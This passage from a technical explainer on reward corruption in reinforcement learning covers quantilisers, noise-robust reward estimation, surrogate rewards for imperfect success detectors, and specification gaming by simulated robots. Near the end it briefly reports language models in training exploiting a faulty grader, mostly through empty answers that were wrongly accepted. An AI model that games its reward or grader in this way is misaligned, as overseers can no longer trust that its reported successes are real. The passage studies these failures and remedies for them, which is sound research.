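Acting at random helps because a learner that seeks out the highest reading in the house finds the fault far more often than it would by chance. This happens because an inflated reading is likely to be the highest. If faults occurred in random places, acting at random wouldn't help.

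The usual ways of adding randomness to a learner don't have this effect. Many algorithms occasionally take a random action, or choose actions with probabilities that rise with their estimated value. If most of the available actions lead to the shower, a robot using either method still spends most of its time there. A quantiliser instead picks at random from a list of states, where the shower appears only once however many actions lead to it.

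Everitt and colleagues tested this on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile gave a reward reading of 1, but its true reward was 0. The true reward was 0.9 on each goal tile and 0.1 on each empty tile. The table shows the average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard algorithm that learns the value of each action, and its softmax version chooses actions with higher estimated values more often. The last column shows the expected true reward from picking a qualifying tile uniformly at random.

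| Goal tiles | Q-learning | Softmax Q-learning | Quantiliser, δ = 0.2 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.5 | Quantiliser, δ = 0.8 | Fair draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.009 | 0.035 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.074 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.111 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

The quantiliser did much better than Q-learning in most cases, even though most tiles were poor, so the grid didn't satisfy the theorem's condition on good states. With two or four goals, its results are close to what a fair draw would give. The single-goal results are harder to explain, because all three thresholds select the same two tiles, the goal and the corrupt one, and should therefore give about the same result. At $\delta = 0.8$, the true reward is consistent with the agent reaching the goal in about 5% of runs instead of 50%. Everitt and colleagues don't explain the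 difference, which probably comes from how the agent explored or estimated rewards.

The averages also hide how much each robot's outcome depends on chance. With four goals and one corrupt tile, a robot that picks among them with equal odds has a one in five chance of choosing the corrupt tile, where it then stays permanently.

Few household tasks reward a robot for standing still, so a useful quantiliser would have to choose among whole policies. Picking at random from the best-scoring policies isn't enough, because they might all pass through the same shower. Everitt and colleagues describe a version that samples policies whose rewards come from different states, but it has to estimate the value of every fixed policy, and they call it unsuitable for practical use.

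Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested a simpler quantiliser, which imitates only the top-scoring human demonstrations, on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a standard learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilisers beat the standard learner on all three tasks. Compared with simply imitating all the demonstrations, they did clearly better only in the hopping task (using the top 1%) and somewhat worse in the other two.

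Carey also proved that quantilisation has the best guarantee only when there is a limit on how far the reward can *underrate* an option. The method suits the shower example because the reward overrates the shower. If the reward can underrate some options without limit, quantilisation has no guarantee, and plain imitation is the safest choice.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the further problem of choosing the threshold. Raising it seems to improve performance until the agent fails, perhaps suddenly. For example, if the 100 rooms have readings of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, a threshold of 0.99 leaves only two rooms, and both could be corrupt.

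### Which assumptions could a real robot meet?

Reward corruption cannot be detected in general, so each remedy relies on an assumption about where or how the reward goes wrong. Some of these assumptions are easier to justify for a real house than others.

*Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) assumes that true rewards change gradually between similar states, while a corrupt reward differs sharply from those of nearby states. Its algorithm identifies the states that break this pattern, and an ordinary learner can then find the best policy without them. The algorithm worked in two small grid worlds.

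Suppose, for example, that the true rewards of neighbouring floor tiles never differ by more than 0.1. The shower tile reads 1 and the four tiles around it read about 0.3. The shower reading conflicts with all four neighbours, while each neighbour conflicts only with the shower, so the shower reading is probably the faulty one. This rule would miss a fault that grew slowly as the robot approached the steam, because no reading would differ sharply from its neighbours. It would also reject sparse rewards, which spike by design. If placing a cup on a shelf earns 1 and holding it a centimetre above the shelf earns 0, the robot would discard its only success signal. The designer could define "similar" so that the goal counts as far from everything around it, but that requires knowing in advance which spikes are real.

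**The fault is temporary.** Wei, Dann and Zimmert (2021), in *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning*, measure corruption by its total amount, $C$ (here a number, not the corruption function), and assume nothing about where it occurs. Their algorithm works without being given $C$ in advance, and its regret over $T$ episodes grows roughly as $\sqrt{T} + C$. Suppose the rewards in each episode add up to at most 1, and the sensor fails badly in 50 of 10,000 episodes. Leaving out constants and logarithms, ordinary learning contributes about 100 to the regret and the faulty sensor about 50, for a total loss of about 0.015 per episode.

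The shower is different because its fault is permanent. Wei and colleagues count the largest error anywhere in the environment in each episode, whether or not the robot goes there. The sensor always reads 1 in the shower, where the true reward is 0, so the shower adds to $C$ in every episode. The bound then grows as fast as the number of episodes and guarantees almost nothing. This assumption therefore suits a loose cable better than a sensor that fails whenever it gets wet.

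**The robot has a trusted test bench.** Engineers can check a sensor carefully in the lab, so a real robot can plausibly have some safe states. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) builds a learner around a starting set of uncorrupted experience. The program first learns to predict rewards from this set. Whenever a new reward differs from the prediction, the program trains two copies of the learner, one with the new experience and one without, and compares the resulting policies using its current estimate of reward. It discards the experience if including it would lead to a worse policy by that estimate.

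The new method was tested on three simulated robots with added faults. An arm received a false bonus of 50 for holding its tip in a small region. A four-legged robot received one when it ran fast and hit the ground hard, which imitated an overloaded motion sensor. A running robot received one when a speed sensor failed close to the ground. The standard learner exploited the faults, while the new method performed about as well as a learner trained on the true reward. It also did much better than a policy that stopped learning after the trusted data, so the robots could keep learning safely.

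The trusted data was easy to collect for these three robots because random movement almost never triggered the faults, so the recordings were clean enough. In four grid worlds, random exploration quickly found the faults, so Opryshko and colleagues had to collect the data in versions with the faults removed. A household robot that wanders into the shower on its first day is more like the grid worlds, and its trusted data would have to be collected in the lab.

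The no-free-lunch argument still applies to anything the trusted data doesn't cover. If the arm's bonus of 50 had been genuine, the program would have received the same numbers and discarded the same experiences. Opryshko and colleagues prove that their method rejects any experience that would lower the true return by more than twice the error in the method's reward estimate, but they can't guarantee that this error is small.

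A test bench also helps only if it receives good information about the shower. A supervisor in the lab can judge a recording of the robot's morning, but not if the camera was fogged up.

Several sensors rarely fail together. With three sensors the robot can tolerate one fault, and with five it can tolerate two. If each sensor is independently wrong 5% of the time, at least two out of three are wrong about 0.7% of the time, and at least three out of five about 0.1%.

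Independent sensors are hard to get. If the robot carries three reward sensors on one circuit board, water on the board can corrupt all of them, so they count as a single observer. Steam can do the same to separate cameras. If it blinds every camera in the bathroom at once 2% of the time, the majority is wrong at least that often, however many cameras there are. A pressure sensor in the shower floor would then help more than another camera.

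## Simulated robots trained on noisy rewards: what averaging corrects and what it leaves

A robot with only one sensor can still average its readings over time. This removes pure noise but takes extra trials, and much of the research on noisy rewards is about reducing how many are needed.

### How noise reaches the value estimates and the policy

Suppose a robot visits the same state again and again, and its sensor adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.4$ to each reward. Every temporal-difference update moves the state's value estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the latest target, so the estimate never quite settles. If the value of the next state is fixed, the variance of the estimate levels off at

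$$\frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}\,\sigma^2$$

The estimate keeps fluctuating, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 at a learning rate of 0.1 and 0.23 at a learning rate of 0.5. A lower learning rate makes the estimate steadier but also slows learning. The robot uses this estimate to update its estimates for earlier states, so the noise spreads backwards, as the faulty reading did in the cup example.

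Many robots learn by *policy gradient*, which adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ directly. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of the weights raises the expected return fastest. REINFORCE, the classic method, estimates it from an episode like this:

$$\hat g = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\;\hat G_t$$

The first factor is the change in the weights that makes the action $a_t$ more likely in state $s_t$. The second, $\hat G_t$, is the observed return from step $t$ onwards and determines how far to move in that direction.

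A return adds up the noise of many steps. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, noise of 0.4 per step grows to about 2.8 in the return of a long episode. But the robot chooses its action before the sensor errs, so an upward error is as likely to follow a bad action as a good one. In *On Training in Imagination*, Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026) prove that independent, zero-mean noise leaves the expected REINFORCE gradient unchanged. The noise does add variance to the gradient estimate, but averaging over $K$ episodes shrinks their upper bound on this added variance in proportion to $1/K$.

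### Baselines, advantages, clipping and batches

An action can't affect rewards that came before it, so $\hat G_t$ in the formula above leaves them out. In a 150-step episode without discounting, this roughly halves the noise variance in the return used to weight each action, averaged over the episode.

A *baseline* $b(s)$ is a number that the learner subtracts from the return. It may depend on the state but not on the action. Ng (2026), in *ESE 6510 Note 2*, shows why the subtraction doesn't change the expected gradient. For any state $s$, the subtracted term averages to

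$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,b(s) = b(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

The first step uses $\nabla \log \pi = \nabla\pi/\pi$. The second uses the fact that the action probabilities add up to 1 for any weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero.

Suppose a robot turns left or right with equal probability, and its policy has a single weight, the log-odds of turning right. Turning right returns 11 and turning left returns 10. Each gradient estimate is the return multiplied by +0.5 for a right turn or −0.5 for a left turn, which gives 5.5 or −5. These average to the correct gradient, 0.25, but each is off by 5.25. Subtracting a baseline of 10.5 from the returns changes the estimates to 0.5 × 0.5 and −0.5 × −0.5, which both equal 0.25.

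Sensor noise of 0.4 in each return adds noise of 0.2 to the gradient estimate, with or without the baseline. The baseline removes only the variance that comes from multiplying every action by a large common number.

Ng derives the baseline that gives the lowest variance, a weighted average of the returns that is usually close to the value function $V(s)$. The return minus $V(s)$ estimates the action's *advantage*, or how much better the action turned out than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

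*Generalised advantage estimation*, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), also limits how many noisy rewards enter each estimate. It builds the advantage from temporal-difference errors:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = \tilde r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the full return minus the value function, and the noise of 0.4 per step again adds up to about 2.8. With $\lambda = 0.95$ it adds up to about 1.2, and with $\lambda = 0$ only a single reward's noise remains. These figures leave out any error in $V$. A low $\lambda$ makes the estimate depend more on $V$, which reduces variance but adds bias if $V$ is wrong.

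Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm for simulated robots, also restrains each update by *clipping*. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\big(\rho_t \hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, an action with a positive advantage stops contributing to the update once it is 20% more likely than before. This limits the damage from one unlucky batch, but it doesn't make the advantage estimates more accurate.

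Larger batches reduce the noise, but because its variance falls as $1/K$ for a batch of $K$ episodes, halving the standard deviation takes four times as many episodes. When people or expensive instruments supply the rewards, the designer can also pay for less noisy ones. Timor and colleagues show that, for a fixed rating budget, the best option is the one with the lowest product of cost and noise variance. Suppose a quick rating costs 1 and has a noise variance of 0.16, so the product is 0.16, while a careful rating costs 4. If the careful rating's variance is 0.02, its product is 0.08 and it is the better choice. If careful raters still disagree with a variance of 0.10, the product is 0.40, and it is better to spend the money on quick ratings of more attempts.

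This calculation covers only the noise in the ratings. More attempts also average out randomness in the robot's behaviour, which is a reason to prefer quick ratings. On a real arm, however, extra attempts take time and cause wear.

### Replacing the reward with a prediction

A policy-gradient learner usually discards its data after each update, even though an old reward is still evidence about the same state and action. Romoff and colleagues keep this evidence in a separate neural network, $\hat R$, which learns to predict the reward by ordinary regression:

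$$\mathcal L(\hat R) = \mathbb E\big[(\tilde r_t - \hat R(s_t))^2\big]$$

The prediction then replaces the observed reward when the learner updates its value function:

$$\mathcal L(V) = \mathbb E\big[(\hat R(s_t) + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t))^2\big]$$

In the cup example, one faulty reading of 0.3 produced an estimate of 0.552 instead of 0.522. If the robot has received 99 readings of 0 for that step and one of 0.3, their average is 0.003, and updating with that average gives 0.5223.

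To see when this reduces variance, Romoff and colleagues consider a small problem where $\hat R$ is simply the mean of $N$ independent rewards for the same step. The ordinary target is $r + \gamma V(s')$, where $s'$ is the next state. Its variance is

$$\mathrm{var}[r] + \mathrm{var}[\gamma V(s')] + 2\,\mathrm{cov}[r,\gamma V(s')]$$

Using the mean divides the first and last terms by $N$. The variance therefore changes by

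$$-\Big(1-\tfrac1N\Big)\Big(\mathrm{var}[r] + 2\,\mathrm{cov}[r,\gamma V(s')]\Big)$$

For $N > 1$, this is a reduction whenever $\mathrm{var}[r] > -2\,\mathrm{cov}[r,\gamma V(s')]$. Sensor noise unrelated to the next state has zero covariance with that state's value, so it always meets the condition.

The condition can fail when a low reward now tends to come with a better next state. Suppose a walking robot's foot grips the ground on half of its steps. Gripping lowers the reward by 1 through motor effort but leads to a state worth 1 more after discounting. The loss and the gain cancel, so the ordinary target has no variance. If the estimator averages the reward over both outcomes, it predicts a reward of −0.5 every time, and the target varies with the value of the next state.

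An estimator that also receives the next state can distinguish the two outcomes. Romoff and colleagues compare three versions, $\hat R(s)$, $\hat R(s,a)$ and $\hat R(s,a,s')$, and their results show that leaving out a relevant input can worsen performance. In Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm has to touch a target and loses reward for using large motor forces. Even without noise, its average return was −99.9 with $\hat R(s)$, compared with about −7 with either of the other versions and −43.1 for random movement. A likely explanation is that $\hat R(s)$ introduces a systematic error by predicting the same force penalty whatever force the arm uses, so training doesn't discourage large forces.

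Extra inputs make the regression harder. The state and action already determine the next state in these simulators, and $\hat R(s,a)$ often did better than $\hat R(s,a,s')$. For Atari games, where rewards depend mostly on the state, Romoff and colleagues used $\hat R(s)$.

The estimator's predictions are poor at the start of training, and some early runs diverged. Romoff and colleagues therefore mixed the predictions with the observed rewards and phased out the observed rewards over the first 100 of about 500 updates.

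### Four robots and three kinds of noise

Romoff and colleagues first tested the idea on a row of five states, where each reward arrived with a probability of 0.5 and was otherwise zero. The estimator made the learned values more accurate, and they stayed accurate at learning rates that made the ordinary estimates erratic.

They then trained four simulated robots for a million steps each, with ten random seeds per setting. The robots were Reacher, the one-legged Hopper, the two-legged Walker, and HalfCheetah, a two-dimensional running robot. They compared $\hat R(s,a,s')$ with two standard learners, PPO and a version of PPO whose value network also learned to predict rewards. The learners trained on corrupted rewards, but the scores below are true returns.

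The *Gaussian* test added noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 to the rewards. The *uniform* test replaced up to 40% of the rewards with random numbers between −1 and 1. The *dropout* test replaced between 60% and 95% of the rewards with zero.

At the highest noise levels, reward estimation brought an average gain of 176% under Gaussian noise and 557% under uniform noise. Without noise, it lowered performance by about 8%. These percentages come from the formula

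$$\frac{\text{return with estimation} - \text{best standard return}}{|\text{best standard return} - \text{return of random movement}|}$$

The denominator becomes very small when the standard learner performs about as well as random movement. On HalfCheetah with 40% uniform noise, the best standard return was −305, random movement scored −272, and reward estimation scored 368. Dividing the improvement of 673 by the gap of 33 between the standard learner and random movement gives a gain of 2,044%. Without HalfCheetah, the average gain under uniform noise is 62%.

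To make the results easier to compare, the table uses a fixed scale on which 0 is the return from random movement and 100 is the best standard return for the same robot without noise.

| Robot | Gaussian noise of 0.4: standard, then with estimation | Published gain | 40% uniform noise: standard, then with estimation | Published gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 8, then 48 | 494% | −2, then 37 | 2,044% |
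| Hopper | 59, then 79 | 33% | 38, then 79 | 110% |
| Walker | 15, then 37 | 151% | 12, then 16 | 35% |
| Reacher | 38, then 47 | 25% | 14, then 20 | 40% |
| Average | 30, then 53 | 176% | 16, then 38 | 557% |

On this scale, the average improvement is about 23 points under both kinds of noise. That is still a large gain, but Walker and Reacher remained far below their noise-free performance.

Under dropout, the average gain was between −5% and 4% when 60% to 80% of the rewards were missing, 59% when 90% were missing and 105% when 95% were missing. Reacher gained 83% at 95% dropout, but its return of −44.3 was slightly worse than that of random movement. Milder dropout did little harm, so there was little to correct. On HalfCheetah, for example, PPO scored 1,239 with 90% of the rewards missing and 1,392 with all of them. Romoff and colleagues suspect that the estimator performed poorly because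 nearly all of its training examples were zeros.

To check whether the estimator reduced variance, they also learned new value functions for trained policies and measured the variance of the targets. On average, the variance fell by 59.7% under Gaussian noise, 76.7% under uniform noise and 62.5% under dropout. But some of this reduction seems to have come from smoothing away real differences in reward. On Reacher without noise, the variance fell from 4.9 to 0.02, whereas a perfect estimator would have left it unchanged. This may also help explain why the method did worse on clean rewards.

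### The noise never changed the ranking

All three kinds of noise preserve the order of policies by expected return. Gaussian noise with a mean of zero doesn't change the expected reward at all. Dropout, as before, shrinks every policy's expected return by the same factor. Uniform replacement of a fraction $\epsilon$ of the rewards does the same, because the random numbers between −1 and 1 average to zero:

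$$\mathbb E[\tilde r] = (1-\epsilon)\,r + \epsilon\cdot 0 = (1-\epsilon)\,r$$

With 40% replacement, the factor is 0.6.

This depends on the range of the random numbers. If they ran from 0 to 1 instead, replacing 40% of the rewards would add 0.2 to the average reward at every step. Hopper's episode ends when it falls over, so it would receive this bonus for as long as it stayed upright, whether or not it moved forwards.

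Romoff and colleagues suggest that uniform replacement could represent misspecification, one of their three sources of corruption. But a misspecified reward is most harmful when it ranks the wrong behaviour first, and none of the noise they used did that. Their experiments support reward estimation as a remedy for noise but do not test its effect on misspecification.

### Averaging converges to the observed reward

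The effect on misspecification follows from the mathematics. With true reward $r$, systematic error $b$ and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $N$ independent observations of the same state and action, $\bar r_N$, has an expected value of $r + b$ and a variance of $\sigma^2/N$. Chebyshev's inequality then gives, for any margin $d$,

$$P\big(|\bar r_N - (r+b)| \ge d\big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{N d^2}$$

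The right-hand side goes to zero as $N$ grows, so the mean converges to $r + b$, the average observed reward. This limit equals the true reward only if $b$ is zero.

Regression has the same target. Write $x$ for the estimator's inputs and $\mu(x)$ for the average observed reward given those inputs. For any prediction $f(x)$,

$$\mathbb E\big[(\tilde r - f(x))^2\big] = \mathbb E\big[(\tilde r - \mu(x))^2\big] + \mathbb E\big[(\mu(x) - f(x))^2\big]$$

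The cross term vanishes because $\tilde r - \mu(x)$ averages to zero for every $x$. The first term on the right does not depend on $f$, and the second is smallest when $f = \mu$. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the estimator learns the average observed reward, including its systematic error.

A robot choosing between two actions shows the consequence. Action A has a true reward of 1.0. Action B has a true reward of 0.2, but the sensor adds 1.0 whenever the robot chooses it, so its observed rewards average 1.2. The observed rewards for both actions have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.4. The robot tries each action $N$ times and picks the one with the higher average.

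| Samples of each action | Picks B, sensor adds 1.0 to B | Expected true reward | Picks B, sensor adds 0.6 to B | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.49 | 36% | 0.71 |
| 10 | 87% | 0.31 | 13% | 0.89 |
| 100 | 99.98% | 0.20 | 0.02% | 1.00 |

In the first case, a robot that tossed a coin would earn 0.6 on average, more than one that used its sensor, and each additional sample makes the sensor-guided robot do worse. In the second case, the sensor also overrates B, but by less than the true gap of 0.8, so A still has the higher observed average and more samples help. For two actions with equal noise, averaging helps if the difference between their systematic errors is too small to reverse their true order.

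Timor and colleagues prove a matching result for policy gradients. The expected gradient is the true gradient plus the gradient of the total bias. For a policy that chooses A and B equally often, with the log-odds of B as its single weight, the true gradient is 0.25 × (0.2 − 1.0) = −0.20, which moves the policy away from B. The sensor error of 1.0 adds 0.25, so on average the robot follows a gradient of +0.05, towards B. More episodes reduce the scatter around +0.05 but don't bring the expected gradient closer to −0.20.

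A baseline can't help either, since it subtracts the same number for both actions. Clipping only makes the robot move to B in smaller steps. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes a similar split in language model training, where a noisy grader that does better than chance slows learning, while a systematically misleading one reverses it.

Even when rewards have no systematic error, a robot's estimates converge only if it keeps sampling. *Adaptive Symmetric Reward Noising for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a "Boring Areas Trap", which can arise when some actions have noisier rewards than others. Suppose A is worth 1.0 with noise of 2, and B is worth 0.5 with no noise. A robot tries each action once, then always picks the one with the higher estimate. About 40% of the time, its first reward from A is below 0.5. It then chooses B forever and never collects the samples that would correct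 its estimate of A.

### Later tests on the same robots

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2024) repeated the comparison on the same four robots and found a much smaller benefit from reward estimation. They trained for two million steps, used 20 seeds per setting and added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 to 2. The table shows true returns averaged over all their noise levels.

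| Noise | Learner | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Walker | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | PPO | 2,699 | 2,736 | 2,049 | −10.1 |
| Gaussian | With reward estimation | 2,709 | 2,872 | 2,084 | −17.0 |
| Uniform, −1 to 1 | PPO | 2,744 | 2,779 | 1,955 | −7.7 |
| Uniform, −1 to 1 | With reward estimation | 2,575 | 2,659 | 2,211 | −7.2 |

Noise of 2 probably did so little harm, when noise of 0.4 had been ruinous in the earlier experiments, because the rewards were larger. The dropout measurements of Romoff and colleagues imply that a typical reward was only about 0.07 on HalfCheetah and 0.18 on Reacher when the noise was added. Their software had apparently scaled the rewards down first, since a HalfCheetah return of 1,400 over 1,000 steps is an average of 1.4 per step. Noise of 0.4 was then about two to six times as large as the reward. In the tests of Chen and colleagues, HalfCheetah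 earned about 2.7 per step, more than the standard deviation of the noise. Reward estimation may therefore help mainly when the noise is much larger than the reward.

A little noise can even help. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, PPO scored 2,123 on Hopper with clean rewards and 2,699 with Gaussian noise, perhaps because the noise made the robot explore more. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) deliberately adds noise to encourage exploration in tasks such as getting a simulated humanoid to stand up. Tolerance of reward errors also varies between robots. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) trained simulated robots on reward models of varying accuracy and found that Hopper and HalfCheetah tolerated errors better than Swimmer, a snake-like robot.

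Chen and colleagues also tested errors that can change which policy looks best. They divided the range of rewards into intervals and moved a fraction of the readings from their true interval to others at random. Their own method trains a classifier to predict which interval a reading will fall in, given the state, the action and the next state. It then shifts each reading to the *most common* interval for that step instead of replacing it with the average. (An older correction, which inverts a table of the sensor's error rates, uses only the reading itself.)

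Suppose action A is worth 1.0 and its measured reward is always 1.0. Action B is worth 0.2, and its measured reward is 0.2 on 60% of tries, but a fault makes it 3.0 on the other 40%. B's measured reward averages 1.32, so a robot that compares averages picks B, while a robot that compares the most common measurements picks A because B's is only 0.2.

On HalfCheetah, with ten intervals and half of the readings moved, PPO scored 948, reward estimation 1,166 and the new method 2,259. PPO with clean rewards scored 2,621. With only six intervals and 70% of the readings moved, the new method's score dropped to 540, probably because a wrong interval was sometimes more common than the right one. The method also can't correct a sensor that adds 1.0 to every reading for action B, because the most common reading is then about 1.2.

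*Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Summa and colleagues, 2026) handles misspecification by planning for the worst case, as the cautious robot did when it avoided the lava. The designer specifies a set of rewards that might be true, usually all those within some distance of the written one. An adversary searches this set for the reward that gives the current policy the lowest return, and the policy then trains on that reward.

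Liu and colleagues address noise in the adversary's search. Adding a potential-based term to a reward doesn't change how it ranks policies, so a set of possible rewards contains many that are equivalent. In their smallest example, a robot chooses between two actions that lead to the same next state, and each action's reward can lie anywhere from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so (0.2, 0.5) and (0.6, 0.9) are equivalent. When returns are estimated from a limited number of episodes, noise in the estimates makes the adversary move among equivalent rewards. Liu and colleagues keep one representative of each group, which shrinks the set the adversary has to search without changing the best worst-case return. In their experiments, policies trained this way earned higher returns than earlier robust methods and lost less when the rewards changed.

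The result still depends on which rewards the designer puts in the set. In the earlier example, the sensor makes A look worth 1.0 and B look worth 1.2. If the designer suspects only the reading for B and allows for an error of up to 1.0, the worst case is 1.0 for A and 0.2 for B, so the robot correctly chooses A. If the designer allows for the same error in both readings, the worst case is 0 for A and 0.2 for B, so the robot chooses B again.

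## Success detectors that report success wrongly

On a real robot arm, the reward often comes from a *success detector*, a program that uses a camera image to check whether the task is done. The detector can miss a success or produce a *false positive*, rewarding a failed attempt.

In a hypothetical task, a robot arm holding a cup next to a shelf has to put the cup on the shelf. A detector checks the image at every step and gives a reward of 1 whenever it registers a success. It makes random errors, missing 30% of successes and registering 10% of failures as successes. The episode ends when the arm lets go of the cup. If the arm puts the cup on the shelf at once, it earns 0.7 on average. If it keeps holding the cup beside the shelf, it earns an average of 0.1 per step, which adds up to 1.0 after ten steps and 15 by a time limit of 150 steps.

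These flips don't favour any pose, yet they change which policy is best. For a true reward $r$ of 0 or 1, the average observed reward is

$$\mathbb E[\tilde r \mid r] = 0.1 + 0.6\,r$$

The factor of 0.6 does no harm, but the 0.1 acts like the constant bonus discussed earlier, which favours long episodes.

### Correcting for known error rates

If the designer knows the error rates, there is a simple repair. Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace each reading with a *surrogate reward* whose average equals the true reward. For the cup detector, this means finding a number $x$ to pay for a registered success and a number $y$ to pay otherwise, such that a real success averages 1 and a failure averages 0:

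$$0.7x + 0.3y = 1, \qquad 0.1x + 0.9y = 0$$

The solution is $x = 1.5$ and $y \approx -0.167$. A real success then averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1, and a step of hovering averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0. The arm no longer gains by waiting. In general, with a miss rate of $e_+$ and a false-positive rate of $e_-$,

$$x = \frac{1-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}, \qquad y = \frac{-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}$$

The correction multiplies the variance of the detector's readings by $1/0.6^2$, or about 2.8, raising it from 0.21 to 0.58 after a success and from 0.09 to 0.25 after a failure. A perfect detector would give a reward of exactly 1 after every success, while the surrogate reward is either 1.5 or −0.167. The correction also widens the gap between the average rewards for success and failure from 0.6 to 1, so the two are no harder to tell apart than before.

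The correction becomes unusable as the detector approaches chance. With 50% misses and 40% false positives, the surrogate rewards are 6 and −4, and their variance after a success is 25. When $e_+ + e_-$ reaches 1, the formula divides by zero. At that point a positive reading is equally likely after a success and after a failure, so the detector gives no information.

For more than two reward levels, Wang and colleagues collect the error rates in a *confusion matrix* $C$, whose entry $c_{jk}$ is the probability that a true reward $R_j$ appears as $R_k$. The surrogate rewards are then

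$$\hat R = C^{-1}R$$

For the cup detector, with failure in the first row and success in the second,

$$C = \begin{pmatrix}0.9 & 0.1\\ 0.3 & 0.7\end{pmatrix}, \qquad C^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}-0.167\\ 1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant of this matrix is 0.6, the same as the divisor above. Wang and colleagues prove that Q-learning with surrogate rewards converges to the best policy, and their bound on the number of samples grows with $1/\det(C)^2$. The method works on continuous rewards only after they are divided into intervals. Narrower intervals are more exact but require estimating more error rates.

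Designers seldom know a detector's error rates, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote. Their program collects many readings for the same state and action, takes the most common one as the truth, and counts how often the others disagree. If 70 of 100 readings are positive, it records a success and estimates a 30% miss rate. The method works only if the true reward never varies for a given state and action. If the robot arm's grip fails 30% of the time, a perfect detector would also give about 70 positive readings.

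CartPole, a simulated cart that has to balance a pole for up to 200 steps, shows how much the correction can help. The true reward is 1 for every step, and the noise turns some of these rewards into −1. Balancing remains the best policy as long as fewer than half of them flip. Beyond half, the average reward per step is negative, so the cart does best by dropping the pole quickly. Consistent with this, one deep Q-learning algorithm balanced the pole for 169 steps at a noise level of 0.3 but for only 12 at 0.7. With surrogate rewards it lasted 199 and 195 steps, and with estimated error rates 200 and 191.

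Wang and colleagues also tried averaging the rewards without correcting them, a simple form of reward estimation. Learners trained this way generally failed to find the best policy. Averaging helped in several cases once the surrogate rewards had removed the bias.

Results on Atari games were less consistent. Across five games at a noise level of 0.3, the correction with estimated rates raised PPO's scores by an average of 81%, but its score on Seaquest fell from 409 to 262.

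### One pose that fools the camera

None of this contradicts the theorem of Everitt and colleagues that no robot can detect arbitrary corruption, because Wang and colleagues assume that the error rates are the same in every state. A camera can easily break that assumption. From one angle, the cup may hide the gap between itself and the shelf, so that the detector registers a success 90% of the time while the arm just holds the cup there. The surrogate reward for this pose averages

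$$0.9 \times 1.5 - 0.1 \times 0.167 = 1.33$$

The raw readings average 0.9 for the pose that fools the detector and 0.7 for a real success. The correction subtracts 0.1 and divides by 0.6 everywhere, so the averages become about 1.33 and 1.0, and their order can't change. The arm still earns more from the pose than from a real success, and it can collect that reward at every step. Majority voting doesn't help either, because nine out of ten readings of the pose are positive, which makes it look like a real success that the detector sometimes misses.

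A separate correction for this pose would work. With a false-positive rate of 90% and the usual miss rate of 30%, the formula assigns a reward of −0.5 to a positive reading and 4.5 to a negative one, because in this pose a positive reading is evidence of failure. But someone would first have to find the pose and measure its error rates. Ordinary testing might not reveal it, because if 5 of 1,000 failed test attempts end in this pose, the overall false-positive rate is 10.4% instead of 10%.

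Whether such a rare error matters depends on how the detector is used. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 ways of judging robot behaviour and compares their uses. When engineers use a detector to select training recordings or rank finished policies, the behaviour has not been optimised against the detector's scores, so a rare error averages out over the collection. Reinforcement learning, however, searches for whatever scores highly, so one small region of wrong scores can be enough to spoil the reward.

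A policy can exploit a detector's systematic false positives only if it reaches the situations that trigger them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on imperfect graders in language-model training, uses this test. In one of its cases, models trained on mathematics found answers that the grading program wrongly accepted. Training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs, and 88% of the false positives were empty answers.

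### Why false positives do more harm than missed successes

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, studied rewards from vision-language models in games and simulated navigation, not on physical robots. The models turn a clip of the agent's behaviour into one list of numbers and a written instruction into another. The reward is the *cosine similarity* of the two lists, which is highest when they point in the same direction.

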